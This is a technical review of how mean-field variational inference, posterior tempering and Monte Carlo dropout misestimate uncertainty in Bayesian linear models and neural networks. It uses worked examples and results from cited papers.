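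Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of the mean-field predictive variance to the exact predictive variance averages exactly 1 across the eigenvectors of the exact posterior. With two weights, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance is 92 times too large along the diagonal and 9% too small in each of the other 1,023 directions. They say they have no intuitive explanation for this result, although the algebra is short. For each weight, the mean-field variance times the exact precision equals 1, so these products add up to the number of weights, $P$. Calculating the same total along the eigenvectors gives the sum of the $P$ ratios, so their average is 1.

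That total also leads to the main theorem. Write $S$ for the mean-field covariance, $\alpha$ for the prior precision, $s^2$ for the noise variance and $N$ for the number of training examples. For any covariance $C$, the average predictive variance at the training inputs is

$$\frac{s^2}{N}\left[\text{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C) - \alpha\,\text{Tr}(C)\right]$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term equals $P$ whether $C$ is the exact covariance or the mean-field one. Only the second term differs, so the average excess is

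$$\frac{\alpha s^2}{N}\left[\text{Tr}(\Sigma) - \text{Tr}(S)\right]$$

The bracket is the total amount by which mean-field inference understates the variances of the weights. So the more the approximation understates these variances in total, the more it overstates the variances of the predictions at the training inputs. In the two-weight example, the weight variances add up to 1.01 under the exact posterior and 0.04 under the approximation. The difference, 0.97, is also the excess predictive variance summed over the training inputs.

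A wider prior solves the problem if the training inputs constrain every direction, because the excess then vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to zero. But a direction without data has an exact variance of $1/\alpha$, which cancels the factor of $\alpha$ in the excess. In the two-weight example, widening the prior without limit raises the total excess slightly, from 0.97 to 1.

Narrowing the prior reduces the excess variance but makes the model underfit. With 1,024 weights, raising the prior precision from 1 to 100 cuts the mean-field variance at the diagonal input from 0.91 to 0.01, close to the correct value. It also shrinks the estimated slope along the diagonal from 99% of the least-squares value to 50%. Using the prior to correct the approximation therefore brings back the conflict between shrinkage and uncertainty, even though the original prior was right for this problem.

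The theorem applies only to the training inputs. The abstract extends it to any new input from the same distribution, which is too strong. If inputs are equally likely to point in every direction, another result in the paper implies that mean-field inference understates the average variance at new inputs, even though it overstates the variance at the training inputs. It overstates the variance at new inputs too only if they vary mostly in the same few directions as the training inputs.

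### Why one temperature cannot serve both kinds of input

Cooling cannot correct all the variances here, because it multiplies them by the same number and some are too large while others are too small. For the example with 1,024 weights, the table shows how much the expected NLL on a new observation exceeds the exact posterior's, if the true weights follow the exact posterior.

| Temperature | Diagonal input | Perpendicular input |
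|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0005 |
| 0.011 | 0 | 0.149 |

At $T = 1$, the approximation is almost perfect on the unfamiliar input and poor on the familiar one. Cooling to $T = 0.011$ reverses this. Under Zhang's definition, the mean-field posterior at $T = 1$ underfits if the new inputs resemble the training data, because a narrower posterior lowers both losses. It doesn't underfit if they are perpendicular to the training data, because cooling then only creates false confidence.

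Cooling the posterior too much barely raises the NLL on familiar inputs. At the diagonal input, the NLL of the MAP estimate, which has no spread, is only 0.00002 higher than that of the exact posterior. Odgers and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they averaged simulations of this kind over 10,000 repetitions. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field posterior at $T = 1$ did far worse on familiar inputs than the MAP estimate. This helps explain why tuning the temperature on held-out data from the same source as the training data could produce a very cold posterior.

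Odgers and colleagues next fitted a curve instead of a straight line. They modeled $\text{sinc}(x)$, a wave that dies away on both sides, as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. The model is still linear in its weights, so the formulas hold. With 16 bell-shaped functions, the mean-field prediction was close to the exact one. With 1,024, the exact prediction barely changed, but the mean-field uncertainty became far too wide around the observed points. Lowering the temperature corrected this excess uncertainty.

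They then used 500 bell-shaped functions on real regression datasets from the public UCI repository. To create unfamiliar inputs, they sorted each dataset by one feature and set aside part of the sorted data. They divided the rest at random into training and familiar test inputs, and repeated this for 15 splits. For each split, they searched 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact posterior's predictions. They measured closeness in several ways, including the KL divergence in both directions, the Wasserstein distance and the difference between the variances.

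On every dataset and by every measure, the best temperature was below 1 for the training inputs and the familiar test inputs. It was always higher for the unfamiliar inputs than for the familiar ones, and often above 1. The familiar test inputs were not in the training set, so the excess uncertainty carried over to new data here. However, the experiment measures only approximation error, because its target was the exact posterior. If the prior or the likelihood were wrong, the temperature that best reproduces the exact posterior could differ from the one that best predicts the labels.

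Harvey and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they fitted 20 noisy points from a sine wave using 1,024 features and a single shared variance. The standard ELBO made the predictions much too uncertain. Multiplying the log-likelihood by the ratio of weights to examples brought the mean and the variance near the data close to those of the exact posterior, but made the variance far from the data too small.

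Their multiplier gives the right variance along the data if the training inputs are equally long and at right angles, but it is too small when the inputs overlap. The diagonal example, where all the inputs point the same way, would need a multiplier of 1,024 regardless of the number of examples. Harvey and colleagues also learned the noise level and the smoothness of the curve during training, so some of the poor fit under the standard ELBO may come from bad values for those settings. Odgers and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing such settings with the exact formula for the probability of the training data.

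Odgers and colleagues recommend cooling the whole posterior when the approximation causes the problem, because scaling only the log-likelihood also moves the mean, which is already correct here. They would temper the likelihood instead if the cause were a bad prior, a bad likelihood or data augmentation.

### Neural networks

None of these theorems covers a neural network. In their conference slides, Odgers and colleagues call the extension to deep learning a conjecture and say that cooling "partially" corrects the excess variance. They support the conjecture by arguing that trained networks resemble the diagonal example, because the loss is nearly flat in most directions in weight space and steep in only a few. A mean-field approximation would therefore again spread a small amount of information over many axes.

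They also used IVON, a mean-field training method for deep networks, to train two small networks of depth 2, with widths 16 and 512, on points from a sine wave. The average predictions of both networks fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network was much less certain around the observed points. This matches the sinc experiment, but they did not compute the exact posterior of either network, so the exact uncertainty may also have grown with width.

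Cooling cannot correct a wrong average prediction. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that the average prediction of certain very wide networks can stop depending on the training data. In a simple regression, plotting the average prediction with the training data is enough to distinguish this failure from excess spread.

Excess variance is probably not the whole problem in image classifiers. Cheng and colleagues tested two mean-field methods on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Lowering the temperature helped both methods a lot, but even at their best temperatures they remained the weakest of the methods compared. If the only fault were too much variance around a good average, very low temperatures should have brought them close to an ordinary trained network. Cheng and colleagues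 acknowledge that limited tuning may account for part of the gap.

The evidence that unfamiliar inputs need warmer posteriors is weaker still for networks. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights on school science questions. They kept the original weights fixed and learned a mean-field distribution over a small set of added ones. On harder college-level questions, cooling this distribution to $T = 0.2$ raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9%, while calibration error rose from 12.0% to 12.1% and NLL from 1.27 to 1.28. From the linear theory we would expect overconfidence here, but there was hardly any sign of it. However, the accuracy gain is small compared with the standard errors of about 1 to 2 points in individual subjects. The method also removes the 10% of added weights with the largest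 variance, which may eliminate much of the uncertainty that matters on unfamiliar questions.

A more direct fix is to restore the correlations between weights. In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a variational posterior with correlations among all the weights and reported that approximate Bayesian inference in deep networks is "far from a lost cause". Odgers and colleagues suggest that avoiding the excess variance may explain this success. The diagonal example shows why that is plausible. A distribution with the right correlations can be narrow in the direction of the data and wide in every other direction, which no choice of temperature can achieve.

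## Variational networks that switch off their units and ignore the data

Restoring correlations between weights does not guarantee better predictions. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared three variational approximations on six small regression datasets. The one with correlations predicted worst on five and about as well as the others on the sixth.

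To find out what was going wrong, Trippe and Turner examined a mean-field network fitted to the Boston housing data, which has 506 examples with 13 inputs each. The network had 50 hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies an activation function (here tanh, an S-shaped curve) and passes the result to the output through one more weight. After training, 39 of the 50 units had output weights that were almost certainly close to zero and input weights whose distributions matched the prior. These units no longer affected the predictions, a problem Trippe and Turner call overpruning.

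### Why switching off a unit raises the ELBO

With a standard Gaussian prior, a weight whose fitted distribution has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ adds this much to the KL term:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + v - 1 - \ln v\right)$$

Suppose a working unit has 13 input weights and one output weight, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Together they add at least 10.5 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) to the KL term. If the output weight instead has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the input weights go back to the prior, they add 1.8 nats. Switching the unit off therefore raises the ELBO unless the unit improves the expected log-likelihood of the whole training set by more than 8.7 nats.

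The output weight's posterior has to stay narrow. Returning it to the prior as well would reduce the unit's KL term to zero, but the unit would then add random noise to every prediction.

Once a unit's output weight is zero, the data contain no information about its input weights, so their exact posterior is also the prior. A mean-field distribution describes this part of weight space well. The ELBO is higher there partly because the approximation is more accurate, even though the network fits the data no better.

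Trippe and Turner started training with very small variances, so the network initially behaved much like an ordinary one. The variational objective improved throughout training, but the NLL of the averaged predictions fell at first and then rose slightly on both the training and test data. The final posterior therefore underfit, since an earlier point in the same run had lower NLL on both.

### Why more flexible approximations did worse

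The simplest of the three approximations adds the same amount of Gaussian noise to every weight and learns only the means. Mean-field inference also learns a variance for each weight, and the full-covariance version adds correlations within each layer. Each can represent every distribution the simpler ones can. The table gives the average log-likelihood per held-out example, where higher is better, with standard errors.

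| Approximation | Boston housing | Yacht |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | −2.54 ± 0.07 | −0.70 ± 0.08 |
| Mean-field | −2.62 ± 0.06 | −1.00 ± 0.10 |
| Full covariance | −2.89 ± 0.03 | −2.26 ± 0.02 |

Trippe and Turner's explanation is that the fixed-noise network cannot switch off a unit, because it cannot make the output weight's distribution narrow while leaving the input weights' distributions wide. A more flexible approximation can reach a higher ELBO by switching units off, but this makes its predictions worse.

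The table supports this less strongly than it appears to. On Boston housing, the gap between fixed noise and mean-field is about the size of the standard errors, and on a third dataset, on concrete strength, mean-field did slightly better. The full-covariance results are clearly worse, but that version had to train without a technique that reduces the randomness of the gradients, which Trippe and Turner acknowledge could explain the gap. The fixed-noise network also had an advantage because they chose its noise level by its performance on held-out data, which is close to tuning a temperature, while the mean-field variances came from the ELBO.

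Their control experiment is more convincing. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, used it to generate 5, 25 or 100 noisy points, and fitted the same model to those points, so the prior and the likelihood were correct. They started the variational means at the true weights, with small variances. Many units still switched off, though fewer did with more data, and the fitted functions consisted of a few steps, one for each remaining tanh unit. Neither misspecification nor a bad starting point can explain why the units switched off, which leaves the variational approximation as the likely cause.

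### Wide networks return to the prior

Coker and colleagues proved that very wide variational networks can ignore the data entirely. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, used for regression with Gaussian noise of known variance. The activation function must be odd (reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output) and Lipschitz (its slope is bounded). Tanh meets both conditions, as does the sigmoid after subtracting a constant. The prior on each weight is an independent Gaussian, scaled to keep the spread of the network's outputs about the same at every width.

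Under these conditions, with the dataset held fixed, the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian converge to those of the prior as the network gets wider. The exact posterior's predictions converge instead to those of a Gaussian process fitted to the data.

The proof starts from a limit on the KL term. The prior itself is a possible choice of $q$, with a KL term of zero. The best $q$ has an ELBO at least as high, so its KL term cannot exceed its gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior. That gain is limited, because no fit can be better than perfect. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, write the limit as

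$$\text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{Var}_p(f(x_i)) + y_i^2}{2s^2}$$

where $\text{Var}_p(f(x_i))$ is the variance of the network's output under the prior and $s^2$ is the noise variance. For two observations at −1 and 1, an output variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the limit is 200 nats at every width.

The next step uses the odd activation. If a unit's input weights have a mean of zero, its positive and negative activations cancel and its average activation is zero. Under mean-field inference, the output weight is independent of the input weights, so the unit changes the average prediction only if both have nonzero means. The squares of all the means add up to at most twice the KL term. For one hidden layer of width $M$, $D$ inputs and an activation with a slope of at most 1, this gives

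$$\left|\mathbb{E}_q f(x)\right| \le \text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + \lVert x\rVert^2/D}{M}}$$

The KL term has a fixed limit and the denominator grows, so the average prediction goes to zero.

These bounds are very loose, as Coker and colleagues admit. With a KL term of 200 nats and a single input $x = 1$, the bounds allow an average prediction as large as 8.9 at width 1,000 and 0.28 at width one million. But in their experiment with two observations at −1 and 1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000. They also trained tanh networks on several synthetic and two real datasets, and the error of the average prediction increased with width on all of them.

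*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), an earlier version of the work, compares the variational network with one whose input weights stay at random values while only the output weights learn. Adding units to that second network adds no further penalty. In the variational network, each added unit has input weights that add to the KL term if they move away from the prior, while the number of observations, and therefore the possible gain, stays the same.

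Kurle and colleagues trace the excess penalty to changes in the weights that leave every prediction the same, such as swapping two hidden units, or raising one weight and lowering another. The exact posterior spreads over all these equivalent settings, but a mean-field distribution cannot, which makes its KL term larger. The excess disappears if the approximation returns to the prior.

They calculate the excess for a linear model that predicts the average of $K$ weights. With ten observations at 1, and with the noise variance and the prediction's prior variance both equal to 1, a mean-field distribution that reproduces the exact predictions has an excess of 0.74 nats for every weight after the first. The limit on the whole KL term is 10 nats, so with 15 or more weights the best mean-field distribution cannot reproduce the exact predictions.

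### ReLU and larger networks

Most modern image networks use the ReLU activation, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU isn't an odd function, and Coker and colleagues prove that the theorem fails without oddness. Under the prior, the average activation of a ReLU unit is positive and depends on the network's input. Shifting all the output weights slightly in the same direction therefore changes the average prediction. In their construction, this shift adds only half a nat to the KL term at any width. They built a dataset that the shift fits well, and a ReLU network with about four million units fitted it.

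On the two-observation dataset, however, an equally wide ReLU network stayed close to the prior. On other datasets, Coker and colleagues could not tell whether ReLU networks were converging to the prior, but wider networks still fit the data worse.

ReLU units did better in an independent test. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units to 500 noisy points from a curve. At widths of 1,000 and 2,000, the mean-field predictions returned to the prior with sigmoid units but still followed the data with ReLU units. Sampling from the posterior instead of using a mean-field approximation also avoided the collapse with sigmoid units, which again suggests that the approximation causes the collapse.

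A similar collapse can occur in a large ReLU network. Harvey and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, again with one shared variance for all the weights. Under the standard ELBO, the KL term fell towards zero, the likelihood hardly improved, and accuracy reached only 28.6%. Their multiplier on the log-likelihood raised accuracy to 87.3%. They also learned the width of the prior during training, so the result does not isolate the effect of the approximation.

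### A network with an exact solution

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, call this return to the prior's predictions "prior dominance" and calculate when it happens in a simpler network. (This is not the Zhang whose definition of underfitting appears above.) Their network has one hidden layer and no activation function, so it can only represent linear functions. The $d$ inputs are uncorrelated, each with a mean square of 1. The prior variance is $1/d$ for each input weight and $1/M$ for each output weight.

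Suppose one unit has mean input weights $a$ and mean output weight $b$. Its contribution to the slope of the average prediction is $w = ba$, and its means add $\frac{1}{2}(d\lVert a\rVert^2 + Mb^2)$ to the KL term. For a given $w$, the smallest possible value of this penalty is $\sqrt{dM}\,\lVert w\rVert$. The gain in expected log-likelihood is at most $n\lVert R\rVert\lVert w\rVert/s^2$, where $R$ is the least-squares slope. With the temperature multiplying the KL term, every mean is therefore zero if

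$$T \ge \frac{n\lVert R\rVert}{s^2\sqrt{dM}}$$

Take 100 points, a noise variance of 1, 10 inputs and a least-squares slope of length 1. At $T = 1$, the average prediction ignores the data at any width above 1,000. At width 4,000, it stays at zero for every temperature of 0.5 or more. (The inequality leaves out some small positive terms. Including them moves the threshold at $T = 1$ from 1,000 to about 891.)

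The threshold exists because the penalty and the gain are both proportional to the size of the slope. In ordinary linear regression, weight decay penalises the square of the slope, which is negligible near zero, so it shrinks the slope without removing it. With two layers, the penalty on the product of the weights can remove the slope.

The same calculation applies to the MAP estimate, which has no variances. The table shows how much of the least-squares slope remains at $T = 1$ in the example.

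| Width | MAP estimate | Mean-field average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The exact posterior of a very wide network keeps 0.91 of the slope because it includes correlations between each unit's input and output weights. If the input weights take random values from the prior and the output weights adjust to them, a slope of length 1 requires a KL term of only about 5 nats at any width. With independent weights, the means alone require 100 nats at width 1,000.

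The MAP column shows that the slope is lost mainly because of the prior, not the mean-field variances. The prior on the output weights narrows as the network grows, which amounts to weight decay that increases with width. Keeping the prior's variance fixed would stop the penalty on the slope from growing, but the variance of the prior's predictions would then grow in proportion to the number of units. Increasing the network's size therefore creates the same conflict between regularisation and uncertainty again.

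Zhang and Randrianarisoa temper only the likelihood and leave cold posteriors to future work, but their inequality also limits what a cold posterior can do. Cooling the whole posterior rescales the penalty and the gain equally, so the temperature drops out of the comparison. In the example, the mean-field average therefore stays at zero at every temperature once the width exceeds 1,000. So Odgers and colleagues' advice to cool the whole posterior does not carry over from linear regression, where mean-field inference gets the mean right.

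### The mean and the variance need different temperatures

Tempering the likelihood can restore the slope, but the temperature that gives the right mean does not give the right variance, as the example shows at width 4,000. This variance is for an input of length 1 that points along the slope, and it excludes observation noise.

| Temperature | Share of least-squares slope | Predictive variance |
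|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.064 |
| 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.0091 |
| Exact posterior, very wide network | 0.91 | 0.0091 |

At $T = 0.045$, the mean is right but the variance is seven times too large. Correcting the variance requires a temperature 18 times lower, at which the mean has almost no shrinkage left.

The two thresholds differ because the slope penalty and the prior precision grow at different rates with the width $M$. The slope penalty grows as $\sqrt{M}$, so the temperature has to fall as $1/\sqrt{M}$ to offset it. Nearly all of the excess variance comes from the units whose means are zero. Each of their output weights has a prior precision of $M$, and the data add at most $n/(Ts^2)$ to it. At width 4,000 and $T = 1$, the data add at most 100 to a prior precision of 4,000. The temperature has to fall as $1/M$ for the data to keep affecting these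 variances as the network grows.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove what happens in the limit for every schedule of the form $T = \tau/M^c$, where $\tau$ and $c$ are positive constants:

- If $c$ is below 1/2, the predictions return to the prior.
- At $c = 1/2$, a small enough $\tau$ recovers part of the slope, and one value gives the exact posterior's mean. The variance stays at the prior's value.
- Between 1/2 and 1, the mean reaches the least-squares prediction, still with the prior's variance.
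- At $c = 1$, one value of $\tau$ gives the exact posterior's variance, but the mean remains at least squares.
- Above 1, the variance goes to zero.

So no schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance. How much this matters depends on the data. In the example above, least squares overshoots the exact posterior mean by only 10%. In the paper's simulation, which used 40 much noisier points, the exact mean at the test input was 1.03 and the least-squares prediction was 2.05, so a schedule that got the variance right predicted about twice the exact mean.

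Harvey and colleagues recommend a multiplier equal to the ratio of weights to examples, which is a schedule with $c = 1$. In the 100-point example, it gives a limiting variance of 0.0083, close to the exact 0.0091. But dividing by the number of examples makes the total weight on the data the same however many examples there are. With 1,000 points, the exact variance falls to 0.00099, while the tempered variance stays at 0.0083.

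The limits can also be a poor guide to networks of realistic size. With $c = 0.95$, the variance in the simulation should approach 0.5 as the width grows, but it was 0.29 at a width of about 1,000 and still only 0.36 at a width of 268 million.

These results describe the best possible mean-field distribution, which training may not reach. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained mean-field image classifiers at up to 32 times their normal width. In two control runs at 16 times the normal width, the standard deviations of the weights were within 0.1% of what the KL term alone would have produced in the same number of training steps, so the data had almost no influence on these standard deviations. Yet the averaged predictions were about as accurate as those of a single network at the posterior mean.

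The likely reason is that training ended early. The standard deviations started at 0.01 and reached about 0.026, while the prior's was 0.1, so the KL term would have kept widening them. Good accuracy in a wide variational network therefore does not show that the optimum of the ELBO is good, and this applies to the large networks that later methods have trained successfully.

### Fault or useful compression

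Researchers have also presented switching off weights as an advantage, because it makes networks smaller. Trippe and Turner cite a variational network by Blundell and colleagues that recognises handwritten digits. Removing 98% of its weights raised its error rate only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner still consider this overpruning a shortcoming, and they suspect it explains several other reports of highly compressible variational networks.

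The digit result shows that the removed weights did little in the trained network, but the network might have been better if training had left them in use. Trippe and Turner note that the network did not beat a simpler method that drops connections at random during training, and in their own Boston housing run, the loss rose as units switched off.

Having few working units is not always harmful. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that the best mean-field distribution in their linear network has at most one unit with nonzero means. One unit can represent any linear function, so this limit does not by itself worsen the fit. The fit suffers because that unit's slope shrinks too far and because the other units, whose weights keep nearly their full prior variance, add random output. In a tanh network, however, each unit adds another bend to the function, so losing units limits the shapes the network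 can fit.

Pruning can be worthwhile if the goal is only a small network with good average predictions and the held-out loss stays low. It is harder to defend when the goal is to measure uncertainty. In the control experiment with five data points, the fitted distribution was tightly concentrated around zero for most output weights. Five points could not have established that these weights were zero, and the weights that generated the data were not zero.

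## Monte Carlo dropout: noise that does not shrink as data grow

Dropout also switches off a network's units, but at random and only for one training step at a time. A dropout layer sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and usually divides the surviving outputs by $1-p$ to keep the average signal the same. Randomly dropping units makes them depend less on one another, which reduces overfitting. Most networks use dropout only during training, but Monte Carlo dropout also uses it for prediction and takes the spread of repeated predictions on the same input as the uncertainty.

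Monte Carlo dropout is popular because it works on any network that already has dropout layers, without retraining. But the same dropout rate that regularises the network during training also produces the spread in its predictions.

### Dropout as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the method its Bayesian justification. They argue that dropout training fits a variational distribution to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which they represent as a network with Gaussian priors on its weights. For each layer, the variational distribution has the form

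$$W = M\,\text{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_K), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The matrix $M$ contains the trained weights, and each $z_j$ is a random switch that keeps or removes all the weights leaving one unit. Training adjusts $M$, while the modeller chooses $p$.

The next step is to put this distribution into the ELBO. The expected log-likelihood is an average over all settings of the switches. Drawing one random setting per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and this is what ordinary dropout training does. The KL term comes out as approximately $\frac{1}{2}(1-p)\,l^2\lVert M\rVert^2$, plus terms that don't depend on $M$. Here $l$ is the prior length-scale, and $l^2$ is the prior precision, so a long length-scale means a narrow prior. The KL term therefore acts as weight decay. If $\lambda$ is the strength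 of the decay, $N$ the number of training examples and $\tau$ the noise precision (one over the noise variance), matching the two objectives gives

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

(Gal and Ghahramani use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so their formula has $p$ in place of $1-p$.)

Anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay therefore implicitly assumes a level of label noise. For example, doubling the dataset without changing the weight decay, dropout rate or length-scale halves the implied noise precision. To keep the prior and the noise level fixed, the weight decay has to fall in proportion to $1/N$, but nothing in the formula makes the dropout rate fall as $N$ grows.

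The KL term is approximate because the KL divergence from a set of isolated points to a Gaussian prior is infinite. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis, Gal explains that the derivation replaces each point with a very narrow Gaussian. This adds a constant that grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow. The constant doesn't affect the trained weights, but it makes this version of the ELBO unusable for choosing the prior's width, because maximising it would select an extremely narrow prior whatever the data. Gal shows that restricting the prior to a finite grid of values removes the problem and leaves the weight decay unchanged.

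### One feature, one rate

Take the model $y = \theta x + \text{noise}$ again, now with dropout on its single input and no weight decay. If the trained weight is $w$, the expected squared error on one example is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \frac{wxz}{1-p}\right)^2\right] = (y - wx)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,w^2x^2$$

The last term is the variance of the prediction under dropout. Training penalises exactly the quantity that Monte Carlo dropout later reports as uncertainty.

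Adding up the errors and minimising over $w$ gives $1-p$ times the least-squares weight. At $p = 0.5$, the fitted slope is 1 when the true slope is 2. The individual predictions at $x = 1$ are then 2 when the input survives and 0 when it doesn't, so their standard deviation is 1. Both the fitted slope and this standard deviation stay the same however many examples there are.

Weight decay doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the prior precision and noise variance are both 1, all the observations are at $x = 1$, and their average is 2. The table compares dropout with the exact posterior when the decay follows Gal and Ghahramani's formula.

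| | 4 observations | 400 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior: average slope | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Exact posterior: standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dropout at 0.5: average slope | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Dropout at 0.5: standard deviation | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The spread under dropout grows with more data, because it is proportional to the weight and weight decay shrinks the weight less. The spread is also proportional to the weight in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), which replaces dropout's switches with Gaussian noise whose variance is $p/(1-p)$ times the squared weight.

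A weight at zero therefore has no spread. In the linear regression example, a second weight whose input was always zero in the training data kept its full prior width under the exact posterior. With dropout, weight decay sends that weight to zero, where switching it on and off changes nothing. Dropout therefore removes the uncertainty about the weight that the data don't determine, while adding uncertainty about the one they do.

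Cooling can't fix this either, because with the dropout rate fixed, a temperature on the KL term only rescales the weight decay. Changing the prior's width or the assumed noise also only rescales it. Even with no weight decay, the average slope stays at 1.

Adding units does help. Suppose the model receives $K$ copies of the same feature, and dropout removes each one independently. The best total slope, without weight decay, is the least-squares slope divided by $1 + \frac{p}{(1-p)K}$. At $p = 0.5$ and a true slope of 2, this gives:

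| Copies of the feature | Average slope | Standard deviation at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

A wider network can hold more copies, so those that remain after dropout can compensate for those it removes. This reduces underfitting, whereas extra width in mean-field networks can make the predictions return to the prior. But the spread of the predictions then depends on how many copies the modeller supplied, which is unrelated to the amount of data.

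Deep networks can also adjust their weights to offset the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings. The spread of the predictions differed between the two rates early in training but was almost the same by the end.

### Osband's objection

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) extended the objection to networks of any kind. The paper proved that if the dropout rate and the regulariser are fixed, duplicating every training example leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged, because training minimises an average over the examples and duplication doesn't change that average. The spread of the predictions therefore reflects noise that the method adds, and it can't measure how much evidence the training data provide.

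They admit that the duplicated dataset is somewhat contrived, but the problem matters in practice for an agent that learns by trial and error. Such an agent should explore where it has little experience, and dropout at a fixed rate gives the same uncertainty after one observation of a situation as after a thousand identical ones. Dropout performed poorly in their exploration tests.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) explains the failure by treating the switches as unknowns in the model, each with its own prior probability of being off. I find this explanation more useful than the paper's headline result.

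A Bayesian treatment would use the data to update the probabilities of the dropout switches. Dropout instead finds a single best value for each weight and keeps drawing the switches from their prior.

In the one-feature example, suppose the weight is 2 and the switch has a 50% prior chance of being off. Four observations averaging 2 would reduce that chance to about 0.03%, because a model with the switch off always predicts zero. Dropout keeps the chance at 50%, which is why the slope is halved and the spread stays constant.

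Their main argument is that dropout gives the true model zero probability. They fitted a curve made from ten bell-shaped functions, so dropout could produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different curves, none of which was the true one. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian. The argument is correct, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the predictions, because any distribution over a finite number of points fails the same test, even one made of a thousand samples from the exact posterior.

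*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) also places the noise in the model instead of the approximation. It shows that the dropout objective is a lower bound on a MAP objective under a particular shrinkage prior, which pulls weights towards zero. On this reading, dropout has an underlying Bayesian model to which one could apply a better inference method. This supports dropout as a regulariser, but it gives no reason to trust the spread of predictions from randomly dropping units.

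### Tuning or learning the rate

Osband and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed dropout rate, so the obvious reply is to change the rate as data arrive. Gal's thesis proves that in linear regression, the dropout rate with the highest ELBO goes to zero as the dataset grows.

One way to choose the dropout rate is to try several and compare them on held-out data. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a grid search over the dropout rate and the weight decay. Accuracy clearly peaked at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, while weight decay had only a slight effect, and the final network used a rate of 12.5%. Choosing the rate by accuracy finds the right amount of regularisation but doesn't check whether the spread of the predictions is right. Held-out log-likelihood is a better criterion because it also penalises uncertainty that is too large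 or too small, although a single rate still has to set both the regularisation and the spread.

Searching over dropout rates takes a lot of compute for large networks and is impractical for agents whose data keep growing. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) therefore learn the rate during training. Dropout switches each unit on or off, and this binary choice has no useful gradient with respect to its probability, so they replace it with a continuous variable that is usually close to 0 or 1. The optimiser can then adjust the rate along with the network's weights.

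The training loss also needs the part of the KL term that depends on the rate. For a layer with $K$ inputs, this includes

$$-\frac{K}{N}H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers. The likelihood pushes the rate down and outweighs this term as $N$ grows.

We can see how well this works by applying the objective in Gal's thesis to the regression example, with the prior precision on each weight and the noise variance both set to 1.

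| | Learned rate | Dropout standard deviation | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, 4 observations | 0.0017 | 0.065 | 0.45 |
| One feature, 400 observations | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.05 |
| Ten copies, 4 observations | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Ten copies, 400 observations | 0.0003 | 0.011 | 0.05 |

Learning the dropout rate removes the underfitting. With one feature and four observations, the average slope is 1.60, the same as the exact posterior's. The spread now also shrinks as data grow, but much too quickly, and it is about right in only one of the four cases. This illustrates Osband and colleagues' caveat that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation as data accumulate but has no guarantee on how fast it converges or how close it is to exact inference.

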